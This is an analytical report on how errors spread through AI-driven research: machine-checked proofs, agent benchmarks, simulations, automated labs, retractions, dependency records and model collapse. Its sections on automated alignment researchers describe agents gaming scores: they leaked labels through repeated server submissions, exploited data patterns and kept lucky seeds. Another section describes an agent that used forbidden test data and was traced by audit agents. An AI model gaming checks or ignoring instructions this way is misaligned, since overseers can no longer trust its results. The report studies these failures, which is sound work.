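The second result did not rely on the first, so an error in the first would not carry over to it. By Maier's account, the November paper mentions the October preprints as earlier, smaller savings, along with constructions by online contributors, but its own proof uses a different method. The faster algorithm starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform, and predicts nearly all of its output with a low-degree polynomial. The proof that no algorithm can do much better uses a theory from a companion paper on matrix multiplication.

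A mistake in the October proof would therefore not have affected the November theorem. The November theorem does confirm the October conclusion, at least for linear circuits, because an algorithm that halves the power of the logarithm also beats N log N. But it doesn't confirm the October argument, so an agent that borrows a step from that argument could still inherit a mistake.

November also brought a sharper test of an October result. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. In October OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is at least 9/4, as Aaronson describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). If the November lower bound had been 2.3, at least one of the proofs would have been wrong. Their exact agreement is good evidence for both, though somewhat weaker than it looks, because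 OpenAI's model probably had 9/4 as a target in advance. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that the November paper came with a partial machine-checked proof.

The Fourier result has a fuller Lean proof. Within a day, an outside blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it on an Apple computer in about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, so the proof doesn't rely on unproved results from the companion paper. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check correctly rejected the altered version. Maier notes that the rebuild used Lean's usual kernel and four manual patches, and that the Lean code doesn't include the paper's corollary about multiplying polynomials.

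An agent could still draw a false conclusion from the true theorem by citing it as proof that MRI scanners could run faster. The linear-circuit model ignores memory access and allows constants of any size, and the paper doesn't give the constants in its own algorithm. Even a perfect implementation would save a factor of only four or five on a million samples, before accounting for those constants.

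#### People as readers of AI proofs

If a result has no Lean proof, somebody has to read it to check it, and that takes much longer. The day after the October release, it seemed to Aaronson that hardly any of the proofs were understood by anyone yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on one of the solved problems, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, for two of the paper's central claims, it had to combine statements from all over the text.

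The mathematician David Harvey had a similar experience with the October paper on multiplying large whole numbers, which proposes an algorithm faster than experts widely believed possible. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he calls the result plausible but says he has not checked most of the details. He discussed the algorithm at length with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to understand it. A human reader who relies on a model this way is less independent than one who works alone, though Harvey at least used a model from a different developer.

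### Programs and benchmark scores

Running code can settle some claims outright, such as whether a kissing-number arrangement is valid. In most research, however, the output is only one step towards establishing the claim. If the scoring program in the maths-prompt example marks wrong answers as right, it can print 74% when the model solved less than 74% of the problems. The output also can't show whether the paper describes the program correctly, and incorrect descriptions were common in the papers that Lee and colleagues graded.

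Another problem with benchmark scores is that agents aim for them. The most informative example is Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which also shared their findings with one another.

#### Nine agents on one problem

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and training on correct answers would give 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

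*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI agents trained small open models to judge which of two chat responses people preferred. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum for findings, a store for code and a remote server that scored its predictions. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces and allowed unlimited submissions. Two of them had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

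The agents did best when each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these starting points, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, although they still nearly tripled the human score. Wen and colleagues also found that copying all findings into each agent's workspace worked better than giving agents a search tool, because agents came across findings they would not have known to look for. They don't report how often an agent built on another's mistake.

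#### What the scoring let through

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs on their own tests. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, which was useful because some models were right more often. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such clues from the data.

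Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its answer to one question it was unsure about, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. Some agents trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by luck, and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

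Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so the 0.97 is not simply a product of cheating. But the agents could test against the scored questions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues accept that this made the test set little more than a practice set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

Another agent that reused the method on the same benchmark would also find it hard to notice a trick, because the method would keep scoring well. Wen and colleagues included harder test questions from other sources to catch overfitting, but on maths and code the methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too.

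#### Trying the methods elsewhere

The better evidence comes from applying the methods to new tasks. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chat and tried them on maths and code. They allowed changes to settings but not to the methods.

| | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than no method |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The second method relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse on code than on maths. An agent that read only the chat results could not have known which method would transfer, but trying both on code showed this immediately.

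The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method tested had scored 0.78 on chat. The best method, which scored 0.97, therefore remains untested at that scale.

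The trial also shows how hard it can be to tell why a reused method failed. The method depends on the strong model's initial preferences between two responses, and on production data these were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences badly and that the method itself may be sound. They may be right, but people usually give this explanation when a method fails for them.

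#### The follow-up

Later in 2026 Anthropic applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents trained models to do better on public benchmarks, typically three to five per kind. Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect benchmark result that it closed. This time Anthropic added several of the checks that had been missing. It rejected methods that damaged a set of other abilities, kept some benchmarks hidden from the agents, and had another AI agent read each method before it ran.

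The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. The best ones also worked on the hidden benchmarks, on an automated tool that stages difficult conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

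In the closest thing to a production test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is much more encouraging than the trial on Sonnet 4, but it is still a benchmark score, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement lasts through extensive further training.

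Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and flag attempts to cheat, which it found in 39 of them (2.4%). This is a lower bound, since a model reading these records may miss tricks that other Claude models use. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them because the agents' reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. The agents' ideas were also less varied than one might want. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique, so nearly all of them would share any flaw in it that the benchmarks can't detect.

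### Simulations

A simulation can contradict an agent's claims on questions that no benchmark covers, because it calculates what should happen from physical laws. But its results are reliable only if it includes the relevant physics. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for solid battery electrolytes, materials that carry lithium ions without a liquid. A calculation may predict that ions move quickly through a perfect crystal, but a real sample consists of many small grains. Ions can slow down at the boundaries between grains, and unwanted compounds can form while the material bakes. If the simulation omits these effects, every agent that uses it will overrate the same materials, and running it again will reproduce the error.

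Simulations can also test whether a material is stable without testing whether anyone can make it. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the GNoME paper came out, but that isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Cheetham and Seshadri that asked whether the proposed materials were new, useful, and possible to make with current technology. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests.

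Agents that search for the highest score make this worse, because they favour materials whose properties the simulation overestimates. AlphaEvolve generates programs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and modifies them to make new ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats AlphaEvolve's highest-scoring candidates in materials science as leads, because someone still has to make and measure each one in the lab.

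A mismatch between simulation and experiment could help fix the simulation. Bisht and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for finding good materials will instead drop any candidate that falls short in the laboratory, leaving the fault in the simulation uncorrected to inflate predictions for the next candidate too.

### Laboratory measurements

The best-known case of automated experiments going wrong comes from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the product with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the scan and proposes the next experiment. In 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials on its own within days.

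Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. The experiments took place and the X-ray scans were real measurements, so the dispute was about what the measurements meant. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, from July 2026, concludes from the dispute that people still have to verify and interpret the results of such laboratories.

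Automated laboratories have grown since then. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although a jammed rack can still stop it until a graduate student logs in. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week. Ginkgo Bioworks's robots carry out experiments that scientists anywhere can order in plain language.

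In early 2026 Ginkgo and OpenAI connected an AI agent to this equipment and gave it the goal of lowering the cost of making proteins without living cells. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the agent cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. This claim is easier to trust than the A-Lab's because checking whether a reaction produced more protein requires measuring an amount, while showing that a powder contains a compound nobody has made before also requires interpreting the measurement.

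#### When AI chooses the target and reads the data

A measurement independently checks a claim only if its result doesn't depend on the model that made the claim. In a fully automated laboratory, a model may decide what to test, what counts as success and how to interpret the data, leaving the instrument to supply only the data itself.

An experiment's value as a check depends mostly on how well its data are interpreted. An X-ray scan of a powder produces a pattern of peaks, and software has to work out which compounds could have caused them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software reports the target compound 95% of the time when it is there, and 40% of the time when the powder is really a mixture of known compounds with similar peaks. Someone who was 50% confident that the laboratory had made the compound should then be only about 70% confident after a positive result. Repeating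 the experiment hardly helps, because the same mixture gives the same peaks and the software misreads them the same way.

A laboratory can measure how often its software makes this mistake by mixing in samples of known composition. It can also publish the raw scans so that outsiders can analyse them by another method. Either step would make the measurement more independent than adding a second AI reviewer that sees only the software's conclusion.

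An agent may also read a measurement correctly and then ignore it, as agents often did in the study that *Science News* described. Bisht and colleagues report that this study, by Ríos-García and colleagues, covered more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. The choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, and the software around it for 1.5%. This bears on the question that *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* left open, and suggests that developers can't fix the problem by adding a checking step to the software.

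People ignore measurements as well. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible, and they were hostile to the finding for several years. They eventually accepted it because he didn't discard his measurement, and he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 29 years after the discovery. Bisht and colleagues expect that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern as an error.

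The choice of what to test also matters, because a measurement can't contradict a claim that nobody tests. Bisht and colleagues gave papers on materials science and biology to 12 models from four developers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. For the materials papers, answers from different developers' models had an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where identical answers score 1, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. The biology papers gave similar results.

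These numbers measure how similar the texts are, and two similarly worded hypotheses can still lead to different experiments. But if the pattern carries over to the laboratory, agents will test the same few ideas many times and neglect others. Errors in the neglected areas would then go undetected, no matter how good the instruments were.

### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, describes a widening gap between proposing ideas and testing them. Agents can now produce many hypotheses with little effort, but testing still takes equipment, materials and time. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, because computers can check the results. Cells still take as long to grow as they always did, and automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

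In one of the essay's examples, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance, and had not published the result. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, it gave five explanations within two days and ranked the team's first. Penadés could tell that this explanation was right only because his team had already done the experiments.

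In another example, Gary Peltz at Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, but its third drug and both of Peltz's failed. The sample is tiny, and Co-Scientist's developer selected the example.

If the number of proposals keeps growing faster than the number of experiments, a shrinking share of findings will ever be tested experimentally. The essay recommends that governments invest in shared experimental facilities and automated laboratories. This would allow more tests, but their number would have to rise very fast to keep up with agents that can produce hundreds of hypotheses a day.

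One reply is that not every claim needs its own experiment, because each experiment also tests all the earlier findings it relies on. The voyage on which Fritz Haber hoped to extract gold from seawater tested the figure published in 1878 in this way, but only 45 years later.

Suppose an experiment relies on five earlier findings, each with a 90% chance of being true, and works only if all five are. It will work 59% of the time, and each success confirms all five findings at once. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments could then check up to 500 claims, which makes the bottleneck look less severe.

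Failures are less informative. If the experiment fails, each of the five findings has about a 24% chance of being false, up from 10%, but the failure doesn't show which are false. Overlapping experiments can narrow this down. If two failed experiments have only one finding in common, that finding has about a 48% chance of being false, and after three such failures the chance is about 73%. Having many agents build on the same work can therefore help locate errors, provided that each experiment lists the findings it relies on and somebody compares the failures.

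The reply depends heavily on the assumption that an experiment can't work if one of its premises is false. In practice, scientists and agents adjust an experiment until it works. If an experiment with a false premise still succeeds half the time, a success lowers each finding's chance of being false only from 10% to about 6%. Indirect tests also reach only the findings that some experiment depends on. A false explanation for a real effect may never change what experiments anyone runs or how they run them, and a promising idea that an agent wrongly rejected won't be a premise of any experiment.

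## Whether a correction reaches the work built on the error

When an agent finds a false result, somebody still has to work out which, if any, of the findings built on it are also wrong. Human scientists rarely do this. A journal can retract a paper, but it doesn't re-examine the papers that cite it, and their authors often never hear about the retraction. OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers within a day after the sign error in October, but it had produced all three itself. When the affected work belongs to many groups, nobody has a full list of it.

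### One retracted finding and its users

In the earlier maths prompt example, a faulty scoring program produced a false gain from 70% to 74%. By the time anyone retracts this finding (A), three findings (B, C and D) use it directly, and four more (E to H) build on those three.

| Finding | What it uses | What the retraction requires |
|---|---|---|
| B, a voting method | A's prompt and A's scoring program | Rerun with a correct scoring program |
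| C, a test on other questions | A's prompt, with C's own scoring program | A quick check, after which C stands |
| D, a survey of prompts | The 74% figure | Correct one number |
| E and F | B's method and score | Rerun after B |
| G | C's method | Nothing |
| H | D's way of grouping prompts | Nothing |

A dependency record lists the earlier findings, data and code that each finding uses. An agent can use it to follow the links forward from A and identify all seven findings. It then works in order, rerunning B before E and F because they need B's corrected score, and goes no further along a chain once a result comes out unchanged. The repair takes three reruns and two small checks. Programmers rebuild software in a similar way, recompiling only the parts that depend on a changed file.

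Without a record, a search for papers that mention A finds B, C and D but can easily miss E and F, which may cite only B. Suppose, with an invented rate, that the people or agents behind a finding notice a correction to one of its direct sources and act on it 30% of the time. B and D then each have a 30% chance of repair, while E and F each have only a 9% chance, because B must be corrected first. On average, fewer than one of the four findings that need correcting gets repaired. Four generations out, the chance of repair is below 1%. In the earlier branching example, each generation also had 1.5 times as many false findings as the one before, so most of the false findings would be in generations that corrections hardly ever reach.

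The ease of correcting work built on an error may be the strongest advantage that machine research has over human research. A dependency record makes each correction easier, though it doesn't reduce the number of results that need correcting. Much of an agent's work consists of programs that another agent can rerun overnight, whereas a biologist who learns that a reagent was mislabelled in 2015 can't repeat ten years of animal experiments. So far the advantage is mostly potential, because few research agent systems come with the seeds or execution records needed for a rerun.

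A dependency record contains only the links that somebody declared, so it won't list papers that share an unstated assumption. It would also spread a mistaken retraction as quickly as a correct one.

### Records inside one project

Several systems from 2026 track dependencies within their own work. *CausalSmith* (2026) presents agents that prove theorems about causal inference, the study of how to identify causes from data. The system stores each result as a graph of statements, typically about a hundred with a few hundred links. When one statement changes, the system marks every statement that depends on it as unreviewed and checks those statements again. It also labels results borrowed from the literature and records their sources, so an agent could in principle find every theorem that relies on a retracted paper.

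*EviGraph* (2026) applies the idea to experimental work. When its agents find a weak hypothesis, experiment or claim, they repair it and then regenerate whatever depends on it, in order. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system distinct from the AutoResearchEval benchmark, deals with a harder case, in which someone revises an early step and nothing prompts an agent to look again because both the old and the new version run without an error. The system therefore links runs, evidence, claims, decisions and sentences in the paper, and it exports the paper only if every statement still has support. If either of two experiments is enough to establish a claim, the claim still stands if the other is lost.

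*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of an actual repair. The system works on one hypothesis per round and saves its complete state after every step. Separate "audit agents" can read these saved states and answer a scientist's questions about them. In a project on predicting how mutations affect proteins, the system downloaded some of the test data despite instructions not to use it. An audit agent traced some of its later predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the state from the end of round five, blocked the relevant websites and restarted from round six. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

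The repair was complete but blunt, because the researchers discarded everything after round five and so didn't have to work out which results depended on the download. That is fine for one project with one line of work, but on a shared archive it would mean deleting everyone's findings after a certain date.

#### How well the audit agents worked

Queen and colleagues also measured how well audit agents find false statements. They took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. They scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of accusations that were right and has a maximum of 1. The best agent scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

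The same auditor did worse on records from two other research agents, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In one case, the altered report gave data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits detected the change. The relevant summary didn't include the true number but pointed to another file that did. A record therefore has to be easy to search as well as complete.

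The score of 0.965 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers altered the report after the research had finished. The true values were still in the record, so the auditor only had to find the mismatch. If the agent had used a wrong formula during the research, the report and the record would have agreed. Queen and colleagues accept that the score measures how well auditors detect errors in such records, not whether the science is correct.

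They also ran a small study in which eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 inserted mistakes. The four with an audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted mistake. The four without one reported 21, of which one matched. On average, each person with an agent found 3.5 different inserted mistakes, only about a tenth of the total, compared with 0.25 for each person without one. Four people per group is very few, and the researchers barred the comparison group from using any AI tools, so part of this large gap may only show that AI helps people read code quickly.

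### A record that many agents share

Corrections between groups need a record that spans projects. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, describes one for small research communities whose members use different AI agents. Agents publish data, analyses and arguments to a common history, and nobody can alter a published entry. To correct something, an agent publishes a new entry that names the old one and explains the replacement. The old entry stays, so anyone can see what an earlier argument relied on. A mistaken correction does less harm because another entry can replace it.

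The publisher of an entry must declare which parts count as evidence, and others can cite only those parts to support a claim. An argument can also rest on the conclusion of an earlier argument, which leaves a trail back to the original data. Each piece of evidence needs a stated reason and can include a criterion for what result would contradict the claim.

A correction still doesn't automatically reach the work built on the error. All citations point backwards in time, and Pratt leaves tracing them forwards to other software. The current version stores the entries in a searchable index, so an agent that retracts A can search for A's name, find B, C and D, and then search for each of those, but somebody has to decide to do it. Agents are also meant to replace only their own entries. An agent that finds a mistake in another agent's work should publish a counter-argument, but the mistaken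 entry won't show that it has been disputed.

Even agents that see a correction may ignore it, as most did in Vaid's experiments when an audit had overturned an accepted example. Pratt doesn't test how agents use the record. Pratt's only worked example uses invented data, and the design leaves all judgements of quality to the members.

### When nobody keeps a record

Language models often use retracted papers without detecting the retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) collects some of the evidence. Thelwall and colleagues had a small version of ChatGPT write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and none of the reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns. Yao and colleagues tested three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok) with 93 retracted articles on stem cells, and the chatbots relied on 84 of them. Both studies used models from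 2025 or earlier, and a current agent that looks up each source would probably do better.

Retracted findings are the easy case because a retraction leaves a public mark, but many false findings are never retracted. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the effect, but the earlier papers remain in the literature, including many positive follow-ups. An agent that retrieves only those papers would find a consistent body of evidence and could propose new treatments based on it without fabricating anything.

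Chauhan proposes that benchmarks for research agents penalise the use of retracted work. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. An agent with 50 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.96. Most agents would score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score is informative mainly on contested topics. It also counts only direct citations of retracted papers. In the example above, E and F would both score 1 if they cite B and not A, although both are wrong.

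#### Replication laundering

The risk that Chauhan calls replication laundering begins when one AI system makes a claim and another cites it as evidence. A later reader then sees two sources that seem to confirm the claim, although the second only repeats the first and nobody has run a new experiment.

Suppose one real test raises belief in a claim from 50% to 83%, as in the earlier table. A second independent success would raise it to 96%. If the second paper only repeats the first, belief should stay at 83%, but an agent that counts each paper as a separate test will reach 96%, and 99% after a third paper that repeats the claim. Copied references and protein labels show that text can spread by repetition, and a false scientific claim could spread the same way.

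Chauhan doesn't report an observed case and accepts that the support for this risk is structural, not direct. The conditions for it exist, since agents already cite one another's papers and few platforms trace where a claim began. With a dependency record, an agent could follow both papers back and see that they share one experiment. Under Symposium's rules, agents should look for shared origins like this, and should not treat several pieces of evidence as corroboration without checking where they came from.

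Even a perfect record of which findings rely on which would leave a related problem. Several AI systems may read the same one-sided literature and each find support for the same false claim without citing one another. The literature is one-sided because nobody published the failed studies, so the record cannot link to them.

#### The amplification index

Chauhan also tries to estimate how much an AI research system exaggerates the bias towards positive results. The calculation starts from the null result gap, which is the share of findings that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. All three are rough estimates.

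The index multiplies three factors, one for each stage at which an AI system might favour positive results:

1.4 (finding papers) × 1.3 (summarising them) × 1.2 (judging the output) ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose rounded, conservative values for these multipliers, guided by research on related problems, and says that none was measured in a working AI research system. The 1.4 draws on a finding that strong results in social science were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which describes what people publish rather than what an AI system retrieves. The 1.3 draws on evidence that AI summaries overgeneralise scientific claims, and the 1.2 on research into the biases of language models that grade text.

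The index would still be above 1 with smaller factors. For example, three factors of 1.1 give 1.33. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so even a system that reduced the bias by searching hard for failed replications could not get an index below 1. The index therefore can't be used to determine whether AI systems expose errors or compound them.

It is also unclear what 2.18 multiplies. Multiplying the psychology gap by it gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares. Chauhan says that the result is not a probability and shows only that the system has little pressure left to report failures. If 2.18 multiplies the odds instead, a literature that is 92% positive would look 96% positive, and the gap would grow only from 0.56 to 0.60. On that reading, most of the distortion is in the literature before any AI system reads it.

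### When the error gets into training

A false finding can also reach later agents through their training. Even if somebody corrects B, D, E and F, a language model trained on the original papers may still state the false gain, and no dependency record can list which models learned it.

Most discussion of this has been about model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed it in *Nature* in 2024 by repeatedly training a small language model on text from its previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The rare parts of the original data disappear early because each generation under-samples them, which leaves them out of the next generation's training data.

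That experiment replaced the old data every time, which developers have little reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. In a simple statistical model, they showed why. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the error after n generations is n times the original. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

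1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. This never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in one case and at most 1.55 times in the other.

Keeping the real data preserves variety, but it doesn't remove false claims. Suppose five papers report the correct value of some quantity, and 50 later papers by AI agents repeat a wrong one. If a developer keeps them all, 91% of the papers on the subject give the wrong value. A model trained on them could write fluently about every rare topic and still be wrong about this quantity. A model can also forget rare topics without learning anything false.

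Developers can also keep only the AI-generated data that passes a check. Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found that this can prevent collapse and even improve a model for a while. In the long run, however, the model moves towards the verifier's judgments. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse. A false claim that the verifier accepts will pass in every generation.

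Chauhan suggests that research systems disclose whether their reports can re-enter later training or search. The sample form keeps generated reports out until a person has audited them. That would stop the feedback loop, but human auditing would again be the bottleneck.

### Whether agents can tell where a claim stands

An agent without a record can still search the literature and judge whether scientists currently accept a claim. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* using ProClaim-eval, which contains 718 one-sentence claims from five expert-maintained databases. Most of the claims are about protein interactions or gene regulation, and the rest are about planets and atomic nuclei. The agents judged whether the literature supports each claim, refutes it, or leaves it uncertain.

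This is a fair test of whether corrections reach agents, because many of the 315 false claims were once accepted. They include planets that astronomers later ruled out and protein interactions that curators deleted, in some cases because of a retracted paper. The paper's system, ProClaim, agreed with the experts on 73% of all claims, compared with 68% for Claude Code and Codex. All three used the same search tools and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

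The 85 claims about nuclear physics gave the oddest results. Each is a claim that a particular nucleus has a long-lived excited state, and 77 are true.

| System | Agreed with the experts | Abstained | Wrong | False claims recognised, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProClaim | 52% | 36% | 12% | 4 |
| Claude Code | 22% | 65% | 13% | 1 |
| Codex | 19% | 59% | 22% | 1 |
| FIRE, an earlier fact-checking system | 8% | 12% | 80% | 5 |

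The last column follows from two accuracy measures that Ai and colleagues report. An agent that always answered "supported" would have agreed with the experts 91% of the time, so the low scores don't show that agents believe false claims. Claude Code and Codex mostly declined to answer, while FIRE mostly gave wrong verdicts, rejecting nearly all of the true claims. It recognised five of the eight false claims, but only because it rejected almost everything.

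An agent that abstains on a true finding leaves it unused, while one that wrongly rejects it may tell others to avoid it. The nuclear set has only eight false claims, so it provides very little evidence about whether agents notice corrections.

The 305 claims about pairs of proteins are more informative on that point, since curators had rejected 121 of them. The same two measures imply that Claude Code recognised about 80% of the rejected pairs and Codex about 85%. These rates are encouraging, but the instructions told agents to answer "refuted" if a thorough search found no support, so an agent could get a rejected pair right without finding why curators rejected it. The databases also record what human experts concluded about human research. Nobody has built a similar test for claims that AI agents made and then withdrew.

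Agents may judge a claim better from a structured record of the evidence than from the papers themselves. On a sample of 200 claims, Ai and colleagues gave the model the same papers in different forms. It agreed with the experts 65% of the time when it read the abstracts, 70% when it read the full texts, and 77% when it read a list of extracted facts, each marked with its source and whether it supported the claim.

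### Spending more on checking

If agents keep building on one another's work, it may be worth producing fewer findings and checking more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 100 runs and that 30% of its agents' findings are wrong. If it uses all the runs to produce new findings, it gets 70 true ones and 30 false ones. If it produces 50 and uses the other 50 runs for checks that catch 80% of false findings and wrongly reject 10% of true ones, it keeps about 32 true findings and 3 false ones.

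Checking leaves the group with less than half as many true findings, but makes those it keeps safer to build on. If a later project needs five findings to be true, the chance that all five are is 17% without checking and 63% with it. Checking is therefore most useful where findings support long chains of later work, and of little use where nobody builds on them. It also helps less if the checkers share the producers' blind spots, because they will then catch fewer than 80% of the errors.

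Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues for making papers easier to check instead of just adding more checks. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and skill to keep out a lot of bad work. AI has removed most of that effort, but checking a paper is still slow. Ma argues that better models won't fix this on their own, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse ones. Hiring more reviewers adds capacity without making any single paper easier to check.

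Ma blames the format of papers. An author knows which evidence and assumptions support each claim but writes them up as a continuous story, so every reader has to work out the structure again. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a graph of claims, evidence and assumptions that accompanies the paper. A reviewer can then check one claim and its support without reading the rest, and several reviewers can divide the work. The idea comes from mathematicians who use such graphs to plan large Lean proofs, but most sciences have no program that can certify each step, as Lean does.

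Whether blueprints save time overall depends on how many readers a paper has. If an author spends ten extra hours on a blueprint and each careful reader saves half an hour, it takes 20 readers to make up for the author's time. Few papers get that many, though AI agents could write the blueprints and also be most of the readers. Ma concedes that a dishonest author can fabricate a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper, and that the weakest step of a badly divided argument can be hidden inside one large box. It is still a hypothesis that blueprints save reviewers time, and Ma proposes to test it by comparing how many errors reviewers find in ordinary papers and in blueprints of the same papers.
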